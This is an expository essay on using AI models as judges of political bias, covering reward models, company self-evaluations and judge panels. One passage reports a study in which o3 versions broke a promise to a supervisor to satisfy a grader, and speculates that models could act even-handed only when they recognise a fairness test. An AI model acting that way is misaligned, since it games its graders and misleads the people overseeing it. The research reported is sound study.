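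*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which nine models labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The paper compared their labels with those from AllSides, a service that rates media bias. The sample held equal numbers of each label, so guessing would have got a third right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 48.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5%, and Claude's kappa with the AllSides labels was only 0.22. The commercial models labelled far too many articles as centrist. A judge that does this is too lenient towards slant from both sides, but doesn't favour either one.

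One small open model, Llama 3.1, tended to place articles further right than AllSides did, as a left-wing reader might. Hagendorff likewise cites work in which GPT-4 skewed slightly left of human raters when it classified news sources. These effects are modest, and the labels they were measured against are open to dispute. Kennedy and colleagues treat the AllSides labels as a practical reference rather than the truth.

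Kennedy and colleagues also asked the models to write summaries with a left-wing or right-wing slant, and used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge. Gemini recognised 89% of GPT-5's left-slanted summaries and 61% of its right-slanted ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 95% and 83%. The models may have written weaker right-wing summaries, or Gemini may have been less likely to label a text right-wing. Telling which would require human readers to judge the same summaries.

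Judges may also rely on tone as a shortcut. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares human and AI labels of political news. On strongly partisan topics, both sets of labels showed an article's tone and its perceived ideology to be related in the same direction, but models without extra training overstated the strength of the relationship. On some election coverage, where the partisan signal was weak, the models found a relationship that the human labels did not show. A judge that relies on tone is most likely to misjudge a complex, balanced article whose tone suggests a different political leaning from its content, even though a fairness rubric is supposed to reward such articles.

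### Strictness in the Grokipedia audit

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in October 2025. The company's Grok model writes all of it, and xAI presented the encyclopedia as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. They took each politician's ideology from expert ratings of political parties, not from a language model. Four AI judges then rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor".

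| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |

Across Wikipedia and Grokipedia, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude rated 25% neutral, so a reader's impression of how biased political biographies are would depend heavily on which judge they relied on. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance among several judges, was 0.403. The judges gave exactly the same rating only 24% of the time, but their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia.

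The two encyclopedias also favoured different politicians. The judges rated Grokipedia's articles as more favourable the further right a politician's party stood on economics, and less favourable the more the party supported equality for gay and transgender people. They rated Wikipedia's articles as slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that supported such equality or were open to immigration. Ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in the Grokipedia ratings and 6% in the Wikipedia ratings.

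The judges' definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have favored Wikipedia, so Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. The direction of the rating stayed the same in 93.8% of cases. This shows that the definition did not cause the result, though the judges could have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training.

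The audit separates the judges' strictness from the direction of bias in the articles, but it does not measure each judge's political lean. Its statistical model gives each judge its own baseline to account for strictness, and assumes that a politician's ideology affects all the judges' ratings in the same way. It therefore can't show whether Claude reacts more strongly than Grok to praise of right-wing politicians. If all four judges leaned left, the results would look much like a rightward bias in Grokipedia. Grok's ratings weaken that objection, since judges often favour output from their own model family, but they also showed the smallest difference. Human ratings of the same articles would help settle the question, but the researchers had none.

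### Reactions to a named source

A judge that treats the content of left-wing and right-wing texts alike may still change its verdict when it is told who wrote them. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested this in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, using 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements on 24 topics. The four models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, according to the University of Zurich's summary, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. Each model wrote fifty statements per topic and then rated the full set, sometimes with an invented author and sometimes with none.

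When the prompt named no author, the four models' assessments of a text matched more than 90% of the time. When the prompt attributed the same text to "a person from China", every model agreed with it much less, including the Chinese model, DeepSeek. On geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by as much as 75%. Most models also agreed slightly less with a text when it was attributed to another AI.

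The university's title overstates the result by claiming that AI evaluates texts without bias until the source appears, since four judges that agree with each other could all lean the same way. The study also measured how much the judges agreed with a text, which is a different task from grading fairness. But the experiment does isolate the effect of the source label, because the rest of the text stayed the same.

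Party labels had a similar effect on older models. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated an Austrian experiment in which human coders had rated 200 statements on immigration as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers gave two OpenAI models and two Llama models the same statements with different party names. Compared with no label, a Green Party label made a "positive" rating 13.9 percentage points more likely, and a label from the far-right Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely. Only those two parties' labels had affected the human coders' ratings, but the centre-left and centre-right parties' labels also affected the models' ratings. In the analysis closest to the original, the Green label shifted the models' ratings about twice as much as it had shifted the human coders'.

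Some of this may be reasonable, because "a modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something different in a Green manifesto than in a Freedom Party one, and a coder who wants to know what the party meant should use that information. A judge that has to decide whether a text is accurate or well argued is less justified in using it. The same concern applies when AI search engines choose which outlets to cite. Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that language models consistently favoured left-leaning news sources.

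In other tasks, a judge may barely react to names. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios about violations of international law in which one country attacks or abuses another, then swapped the countries and changed nothing else. Seven open models answered 5,600 such pairs of prompts, which asked them, for instance, to classify the crime or defend the aggressor. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the inconsistency between the two answers in each pair from 0 to 15. All seven models were less consistent when the countries were in conflict or tension than when they were fictional or at peace. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma to 2.11 for one of the Qwen models.

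Such a result could reflect the judge's own attitudes to Russia or Israel, so Abboud and colleagues hid the country names and had the judge score a subset of the pairs again. The new scores matched the old ones almost as closely (0.97, where 1 is identical) as scores from a repeat with the names visible (0.99). Hiding the names lowered scores for real countries in conflict by only 0.20 points more than for fictional ones. The result probably differs from Germani and Spitale's because the tasks were different. Claude compared two answers side by side for double standards, and a view about either country is less likely to affect that comparison than a judgment of whether a statement is right.

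A second judge, GLM-4.7, was stricter, scoring every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order and didn't change the overall findings. The judges agreed less with people. On 50 pairs, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 with each other, while Claude reached 0.50 with them and GLM-4.7 reached 0.33. Half of those pairs were chosen because they were especially hard to agree on. On the other half, chosen at random, Claude reached 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the two humans.

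An operator can easily reduce source effects by hiding names that the judge doesn't need to reach a verdict. When a name might matter, the Zurich researchers suggest running the judge with and without it and comparing the results. Neither measure reduces any political lean in how the judge treats the content.

### What reward models prefer

A reward model's scores are easier to test for political lean than a chatbot's opinions, because the model returns a number for any text. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues tested three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was especially wide on climate change and animal rights, but on taxation the models scored the right-leaning statements higher. The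 largest model leaned furthest, though the three also differed in their training data.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to match the style and length of the two sides' statements, but it may still have written one side's better. The reward models are also old, and they scored statements that stood alone, whereas in practice a reward model scores an answer to a question.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the preferences of seven open reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and matched groups with more extreme ideologies worse. This doesn't look like a simple left lean, but it doesn't contradict Fulay and colleagues, because a model can resemble a group across hundreds of survey questions, many of which have little to do with party politics, and still prefer left-wing statements about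 the climate. The order of best- to worst-matched groups was fairly consistent across the models, so a replacement reward model may favour the same groups' views.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by telling them to answer as a member of a particular group. This made little difference and often made them match that group less well. Chatbots, however, gave less slanted answers when researchers asked them to be neutral. A developer who finds a lean in a reward model may therefore have to retrain it. Most of Elle's data dates from 2024.

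*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines where such preferences come from. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on human preferences. The researchers had ten leading open reward models score every possible one-word answer to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever". One developer had built two reward models from the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

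In positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Each group preferred some values that conservatives stress and some that liberals stress, so the difference does not map onto left and right. The study shows that a judge can have preferences that neither its developer nor the people who supplied the training data chose. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found the inherited difference "surprisingly durable".

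Neither later study repeated the test with matched partisan statements, and none of the three covered the private reward models behind the leading commercial chatbots. The left lean found in 2024 is therefore a real finding about a few open models, but it may or may not hold for the systems most people use.

### The presumed asker

Some of the political lean that researchers measure may be a response to the person who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put political questionnaires to six leading models and collected 30,990 responses. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six leaned left, and on the 500 most partisan survey questions their answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the prompt began with a line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want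 your view on the following question," that share fell to 14–43%, which put every model closer to Republicans. When the prompt presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

To explain the asymmetry, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when no identity was stated, 87% when the asker was described as progressive, and 19% when the asker was described as conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Telling the models that an academic was asking changed almost nothing, as one would expect if the models already treated the asker as an academic.

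The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right when answering a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel read this as accommodation, since a model with fixed left-wing views should move less. The small sample of six models weakens this inference, as does the fact that a model that starts further left has more room to move right. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's account of what an asker wants may differ from the process that produces its answer. They do not dismiss the left lean at baseline, which appeared on three different questionnaires, but they argue that one score under one prompt can't show how a model behaves with everyone.

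The experiment tested opinions, and verdicts might not shift the same way. But a grader's prompt, with its rubric and numbered scale, looks even more like a researcher's work than a questionnaire does. If the accommodation carries over to grading, a grader could lean left because of how developers usually phrase the task. A developer could test for this by having a grader score the same answers with the same rubric several times, changing only the stated politics of the person who wants the grades.

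### From the judge to the trained model

A small lean in a reward model can have a large effect, because training repeats it. Take two answers of equal quality, one from side A and one from side B. The judge's score for each contains random noise with a standard deviation of *s*, and A's answer always gets a bonus of 0.2*s*. The noise in the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2, so the chance that A wins is

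P(A wins) = Φ(0.2*s* / *s*√2) = Φ(0.141) ≈ 0.556

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Side A wins about 55.6% of the comparisons, odds of 1.25 to 1.

A person who checked 100 such pairs would expect A to win about 56, which could easily happen by chance with a fair judge. They would need around 600 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of an A-type answer by the same 1.25.

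| Rounds of training | Odds of A to B | Share of A-type answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 3 | 1.97 | 66% |
| 5 | 3.09 | 76% |
| 10 | 9.57 | 90% |

After ten rounds, an even split becomes roughly 90 to 10, even though neither side's answers were ever better. The calculation is the same whether the bonus goes to the left or the right.

The result depends on the noise being independent and following a bell curve, and on the bonus staying the same size and going to the same side every time. It also depends on each round passing on the judge's preference in full, with nothing counteracting it, such as a second reward for balance or a developer who notices the drift. The bonus of 0.2*s* is an illustration, since no study cited here measured a political lean in those units.

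Real training usually does include something that pushes back. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the model that results when training rewards high scores but penalises distance from the starting model. For two answers A and B, it implies

new odds = old odds × exp(β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

where *r* is the judge's score and β sets how strongly the scores count against the penalty. The ten rounds above correspond to an exponent of about 2.26. With an exponent of 0.5, an even split would move only to 62 to 38 and then stay there. The effect of a lean therefore depends on how hard the developer trains as well as on the judge, and two companies could use the same slightly biased reward model and end up with very different chatbots.

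A model may also learn to act on its beliefs about the grader, which is more general than learning which answers score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

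The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model's choices of coding style also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The effect of preferences attributed to anyone other than the grader changed much less.

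None of these tasks was political, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model receives. But if the tendency extends to politics, a judge's lean could spread further than the calculation with two answers suggests. A model that has learned in general what its grader rewards could apply this to disputes that never came up in training. It could also give even-handed answers when a prompt resembles a fairness test and lean to one side in ordinary conversations. Törnberg and Schimmel's models readily identified a researcher behind the questionnaire, which suggests that models can often recognise such a test.

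## Can a company's own model certify that its models are fair?

Some of the best-known tests of chatbots' political fairness come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a test in which the company's model grades answers, including its own. An old legal rule holds that nobody should judge their own case, even if they would decide it correctly, because the other side has no reason to trust the result.

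The companies also had something to gain from a good score. When Anthropic published its test on 13 November 2025, President Trump had already ordered that chatbots sold to the federal government be free of political bias. Guidance for the agencies buying the chatbots was due within a week, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. Fortune (2025) linked the announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

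### How Paired Prompts works

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts. The company first used a manual version of the test, then automated it, which made it possible to use thousands of prompts. The test combines 150 topics from American politics with nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence, to produce 1,350 pairs of opposing requests.

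The tested model answers both requests in a pair, such as one for an essay supporting a twelve-week abortion limit and one for an essay opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader, then decides whether one response is better or the two are similarly helpful. The rubric's criteria are evidence and persuasiveness for arguments, originality and craft for stories, and thoroughness, clarity and accuracy for explanations.

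Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation that accompanies the code, describes how these verdicts become a score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The test software reads the probability that the grader assigns to C and passes the pair if that probability is above 0.5. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

The percentage score leaves out useful information about which side the failures favor. A model that scores 95% fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. The model is slightly inconsistent if the left's essay is better in half of those pairs and the right's in the other half, but it has a lean if the left's essay is better in all 68. The score is 95% in both cases. The grader's probabilities for A and B show which essay it preferred, so Anthropic could publish the direction of the failures with little extra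 work.

The grader also scores each answer separately on two other measures. "Opposing perspectives" uses a scale from 1, a confident argument without caveats, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find. The test counts a 4 or 5 as acknowledging the other side. "Refusals" measures how often the model declines to do what the user asked.

### The scores of November 2025

Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from competitors. Some received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts.

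| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, which is some evidence against crude favouritism, though Anthropic treats the top four as roughly level. The comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be balanced on political topics, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably change the results, although Gemini came first without one.

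Opus 4.1 scored 46% on opposing perspectives, Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 34% and Llama 31%. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet, which put it behind Grok and Llama, and corrected the figure eleven days later. A high score isn't clearly good, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay and gets one full of caveats hasn't received what they asked for.

### What 92% agreement means

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having two other models grade a subsample of 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that the models were "substantially more consistent" than people.

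Raw agreement is misleading when nearly everything passes. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random, without reading them. Both pass a pair 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement two graders cover:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

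The 90% pass rate is an approximation, because the documentation gives no pass rates for the subsample. The six scores in the table average 89.5%. Anthropic reports the actual kappas, 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus 4.1, and calls both "moderate".

If Claude and GPT-5 each judge 10 pairs out of 100 to be unequal and agree on 92 of the 100, they flag only six of the same pairs. GPT-5 passes the other four that Claude flags. The test is meant to find unequal pairs, so the two companies' models agree much less about bias than a reader would assume from the 92% figure.

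In its documentation, Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and argues that human agreement is a better standard than raw percentages or kappa, but it doesn't report the human graders' pass rate or kappa. If they passed 90% of pairs, their 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.17, far below the models'. If they passed 80%, it would give 0.53, almost the same as the kappa between Claude and GPT-5. The models may well be more consistent than people, but readers can't determine that from these figures.

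Anthropic also compared the overall scores that each grader gave the tested models. The correlation with Sonnet's scores was above 0.99 for Opus 4.1 and 0.86 for GPT-5. With so few models, a single outlier such as Llama 4 can account for much of such a correlation. For the opposing-perspectives measure, Anthropic lowered Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's verdicts as closely as possible, so some of the agreement there comes from the adjustment.

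### One rubric, two readings

The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's staff examined the disputed pairs by hand and describe two patterns in an appendix. In some pairs, one response sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying that the issue is complex and that people disagree. In others, both sides got a helpful answer, but one was clearly better argued or better organised. GPT-5 sometimes rated such pairs as even-handed when Claude did not.

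Both graders had the same political standard in their instructions, but they interpreted "similarly helpful" differently, giving different weight to substance and presentation. Claude's interpretation is closer to even-handedness as Anthropic defines it, and a user who gets a polite evasion while their political opponent gets an essay has a fair complaint. Still, part of Llama's low score comes from the choice of grader, and a reader who saw only "66%" would not know that.

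Claude's interpretation of the rubric is also close to what Anthropic trains Claude to do. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits such as discussing politics "as objectively and fairly as possible", then tests for the same qualities with a Claude model interpreting the rubric. This can give a company an advantage even if the grading is honest, because the company wrote the standard and its competitors were aiming at something slightly different.

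### Agreement and shared blind spots

When Claude and GPT-5 disagree about a pair, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 8% of pairs, their error rates add up to at least 8%, so they average at least 4%. Their disagreement rate doesn't put an upper limit on their errors, because two graders that overlook the same weakness in conservative essays would agree on every one of them.

Anthropic wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in terms that the side would recognise and support. Suppose Claude writes an essay for a religious conservative that defends the twelve-week limit entirely on medical grounds. The essay could be as long, clear and well sourced as the one it is paired with and still leave out the reason the user holds the view. A Claude grader might miss the omission because its standard for a good conservative argument is much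 the same as that of the Claude model that wrote the essay. GPT-5 might miss it too, because it was trained on much of the same public text.

The political scientist Andrew Hall, whose surveys asked thousands of Americans to judge chatbots' answers, favors having people measure bias. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business that measuring users' perceptions and adjusting models accordingly could make the models more widely trusted, and would help policymakers start evaluating bias. He has also found that models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. If so, a model is the wrong tool for measuring bias whichever company made it, and adding a second AI grader doesn't solve the problem.

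Anthropic can reply that it published the prompts and the grading instructions, so a critic can rerun the test with another model or with human readers. This is an advantage over publishing only a score. But publishing the test also makes it less secure, since any developer can now train a model on the questions. Anthropic can add that human readers make mistakes too and that surveys on this scale are expensive, whereas an automated test can run before every release.

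Anthropic reports how often models agreed with each other and how often people agreed with each other, but not how often Claude's verdicts matched people's, either overall or separately for conservatives and progressives. Hall's objection would be much weaker if both groups tended to pass the pairs that Claude passed.

### Graders that favour their own family

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, notes that studies have found AI graders tend to give higher scores to outputs from their own model family. They can also give higher scores to longer answers or answers in a particular style. The institute recommends checking a grader's reliability on each task before trusting it for that task.

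Paired Prompts has some protection against this bias. The same model writes both answers in a pair, so a grader's preference for Claude's style applies to both and shouldn't favor either one. The protection fails if the grader misses the same problems as the writer, or if its preference for a familiar style makes it less sensitive to differences in quality.

Changing the grader gives a rough test of favouritism. If Sonnet 4.5 had strongly favoured its own family, Claude's scores should have fallen when GPT-5 graded instead. Anthropic reports that the largest gap between the two graders was for Llama 4, so any change in Claude's scores was smaller. This is reassuring about strong favouritism but less informative about slight favouritism, because GPT-5 passed some pairs that Sonnet 4.5 failed, and a more lenient grader would tend to hide any drop in Claude's scores.

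### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, a month before Anthropic. It scores answers one at a time instead of in pairs, so favouritism can affect the result directly. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, reads each answer to about 500 questions on 100 topics and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political slant
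- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. OpenAI's main finding was that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the two new models with the least measured bias. OpenAI tested no other company's models and reported no results from another company's grader.

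OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show what its published rules for ChatGPT require, and used them to check the grader, GPT-5. That tests whether GPT-5 applies OpenAI's idea of objectivity, but not whether anyone else shares it. The reference answers did not score zero for bias. OpenAI presents this as a sign of a strict rubric, but the grader may also have found faults that weren't there.

The company published some unflattering results that it could have left out if it wanted only good publicity. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Anthropic's headline score does not include this kind of directional result.

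A commentary on the website of the National Education Policy Center objects to using a language model as the grader and to assuming that presenting both sides is unbiased. It argues that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. OpenAI's definition partly answers the second objection, since it penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But the grader then has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and the two sides often disagree about that.

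OpenAI also reports that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this matters, using data on a different chatbot. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting.

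Suppose people used ChatGPT in the same way and every biased response came up in a political conversation. If we treat responses and conversations as equivalent, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 0.17% of political conversations, or one in 575, were biased. If all the bias fell in conversations about elections and voting, about 2% of those, or one in 50, would be biased. These are upper limits that depend on a borrowed assumption about usage, and even 2% may be acceptable. But the published figure reflects how seldom people discuss politics with ChatGPT more than how it answers when they do.

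### Scores since 2025

Anthropic has continued to publish results from Paired Prompts, but with less detail about the grader.

| Date | Result | Grader named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 95%, Sonnet 4.6 96% | None in the post |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 within about a point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | "A Claude grader" |
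| July 2026 | Opus 5 higher than Opus 4.8 | "A Claude grader" |
| October 2026 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all 99% | None found |

The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which links to the published method but does not name the grader used for the new run. The June and July results come from system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In the June card, Anthropic says that a small software change slightly altered earlier models' results, and it leaves out one model that it had not retested. It is therefore safer to compare results within one card than between cards.

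Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more informative in other respects. It gives results with and without the system prompt, which the 2025 comparison did not. It also describes a specific fault in the previous model, Opus 4.8, which was more likely than Opus 5 to write a fuller essay for one side or attach disclaimers to only one. The improvement was largest without the system prompt. On Claude.ai, the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views rose from 59.5% to 75.8%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

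The 99% figure appears in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site checked five Anthropic pages, and none gave the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October run. If Anthropic used the usual 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% would have a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so a rise to 99% is too large to be chance. The rise could reflect fairer answers, a newer and more lenient grader, or changes in the test itself. Anthropic could separate these explanations by having Sonnet 4.5 grade the new answers, or by having the current grader mark the 2025 answers.

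The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own small test with 36 mirrored pairs and graders from outside Anthropic. A Qwen model from Alibaba passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed each on 35. These results are consistent with a high score, but with so few pairs the true rates could be as low as 82%. They are also weak evidence because AI runs the site and the article credits Claude Opus 5 as a judge.

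OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of one email request in seven of ten attempts, and the Democratic version in one of ten. A test that runs each request only once could easily miss this difference.

A near-perfect score also reflects only one kind of fairness. Opus 4.8 did about as well as other Claude models on Anthropic's test in June 2026, the same month the Washington Post found that 43% of the model's short answers contained only left-leaning arguments. As scores approach 100%, a test becomes less useful for comparing models, and the remaining disputes shift to questions the test does not cover.

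### An outside check on the grader

Anthropic has set a stricter standard for judging other risks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic wants such evaluators to be expert, including in how tests go wrong, and independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it. A Claude grader using Anthropic's rubric is not independent in that sense, whatever its expertise.

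Anthropic said in April that it was working with three outside groups on a broader review of how its models handle free expression: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech, which is based at Vanderbilt University. Such a review can find faults that a fixed test misses, but it does not independently check the grader that produced the published score.

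Outsiders could check the grader without marking all 1,350 pairs. They could take 200 pairs of equally good essays and damage one essay in each, for instance by removing its best evidence. The damaged essay would be the left-wing one in half the pairs and the right-wing one in the other half. Readers from both sides would first confirm that the damage was comparable. If Claude missed ten of the damaged left-wing essays and thirty of the damaged right-wing ones, it would be too lenient towards weak right-wing answers. If it missed about ten of each, sceptics would have a reason to trust its other verdicts even if they did not trust Anthropic.

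## Does a panel of different models correct the lean of one?

A developer who distrusts a single AI judge can use a panel that combines the verdicts of several. If one judge is too hard on conservative essays and another is too hard on progressive ones, their mistakes can cancel out. A panel corrects much less when its members make the same mistakes, and recent measurements show that leading models from different companies often do.

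### Choosing the judges and combining their verdicts

The best-known design, the Panel of LLM evaluators (PoLL, 2024), uses several smaller models from different families. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating language models, reports that PoLL did better than a single leading model on several datasets and cost up to seven times less. Researchers who study politics sometimes choose judges by country or by known lean. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Chalkidis used one model each from China, the European Union and the United States. Khetan and Khetan chose judges from the left, centre and right of the models they had tested.

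The best way to combine verdicts depends on what the judges are deciding and who suffers from a mistake. A majority vote suits yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer uses loaded wording. A mean suits scores because it reflects how far each judge thinks an answer leans. One extreme score can shift a mean a lot, so LLM-FACETS also offers a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme scores. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* uses a mean for an answer's political position and a majority vote for each of four faults.

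A classifier that blocks answers might need a unanimous panel, since the user is the one harmed by a wrong refusal. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that developers often keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it. This filtering removes noise, but on political topics it may also remove the disputed answers that a model most needs to learn from.

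An operator can also send an answer to people when the judges disagree. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an existing method that instead passes a case to a stronger model when a single judge is unsure. But passing a case to another model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

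### What a vote can fix

Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 20% of the good answers from one political side. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong about the same answer is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes always coincide, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, so the two extra judges add no accuracy. For a case between this and full independence, suppose that on 60% of answers a shared cause, such as a gap in everyone's training data, gives all three judges the same verdict, right or wrong. On the other 40% they judge independently, and the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Overall, the majority is then wrong 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10.4% ≈ 16.2% of the time.

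| Outcome for a good answer | Independent mistakes | Shared cause in 60% of cases | Mistakes always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rejects it | 10.4% | 16.2% | 20% |
| All three reject it | 0.8% | 12.3% | 20% |
| At least one rejects it | 48.8% | 31.5% | 20% |
| The judges split | 48.0% | 19.2% | 0% |

When the judges' mistakes share a cause, requiring all three to agree before rejecting an answer still produces wrong rejections 12.3% of the time, though it would eliminate almost all of them if the judges erred independently. The rule also lets more bad answers through. Escalating split decisions to a person has the same problem, because judges that share their mistakes split less often, and an answer that all three wrongly reject is never escalated.

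Voting reduces strictness more than it reduces lean. Suppose the same three judges each wrongly reject 20% of one side's good answers but only 10% of the other's, a lean of 10 percentage points. If their mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly rejects 10.4% and 2.8%, a lean of 7.6 points. With the shared cause, the figures are 16.2% and 7.1%, and the lean is still 9 points.

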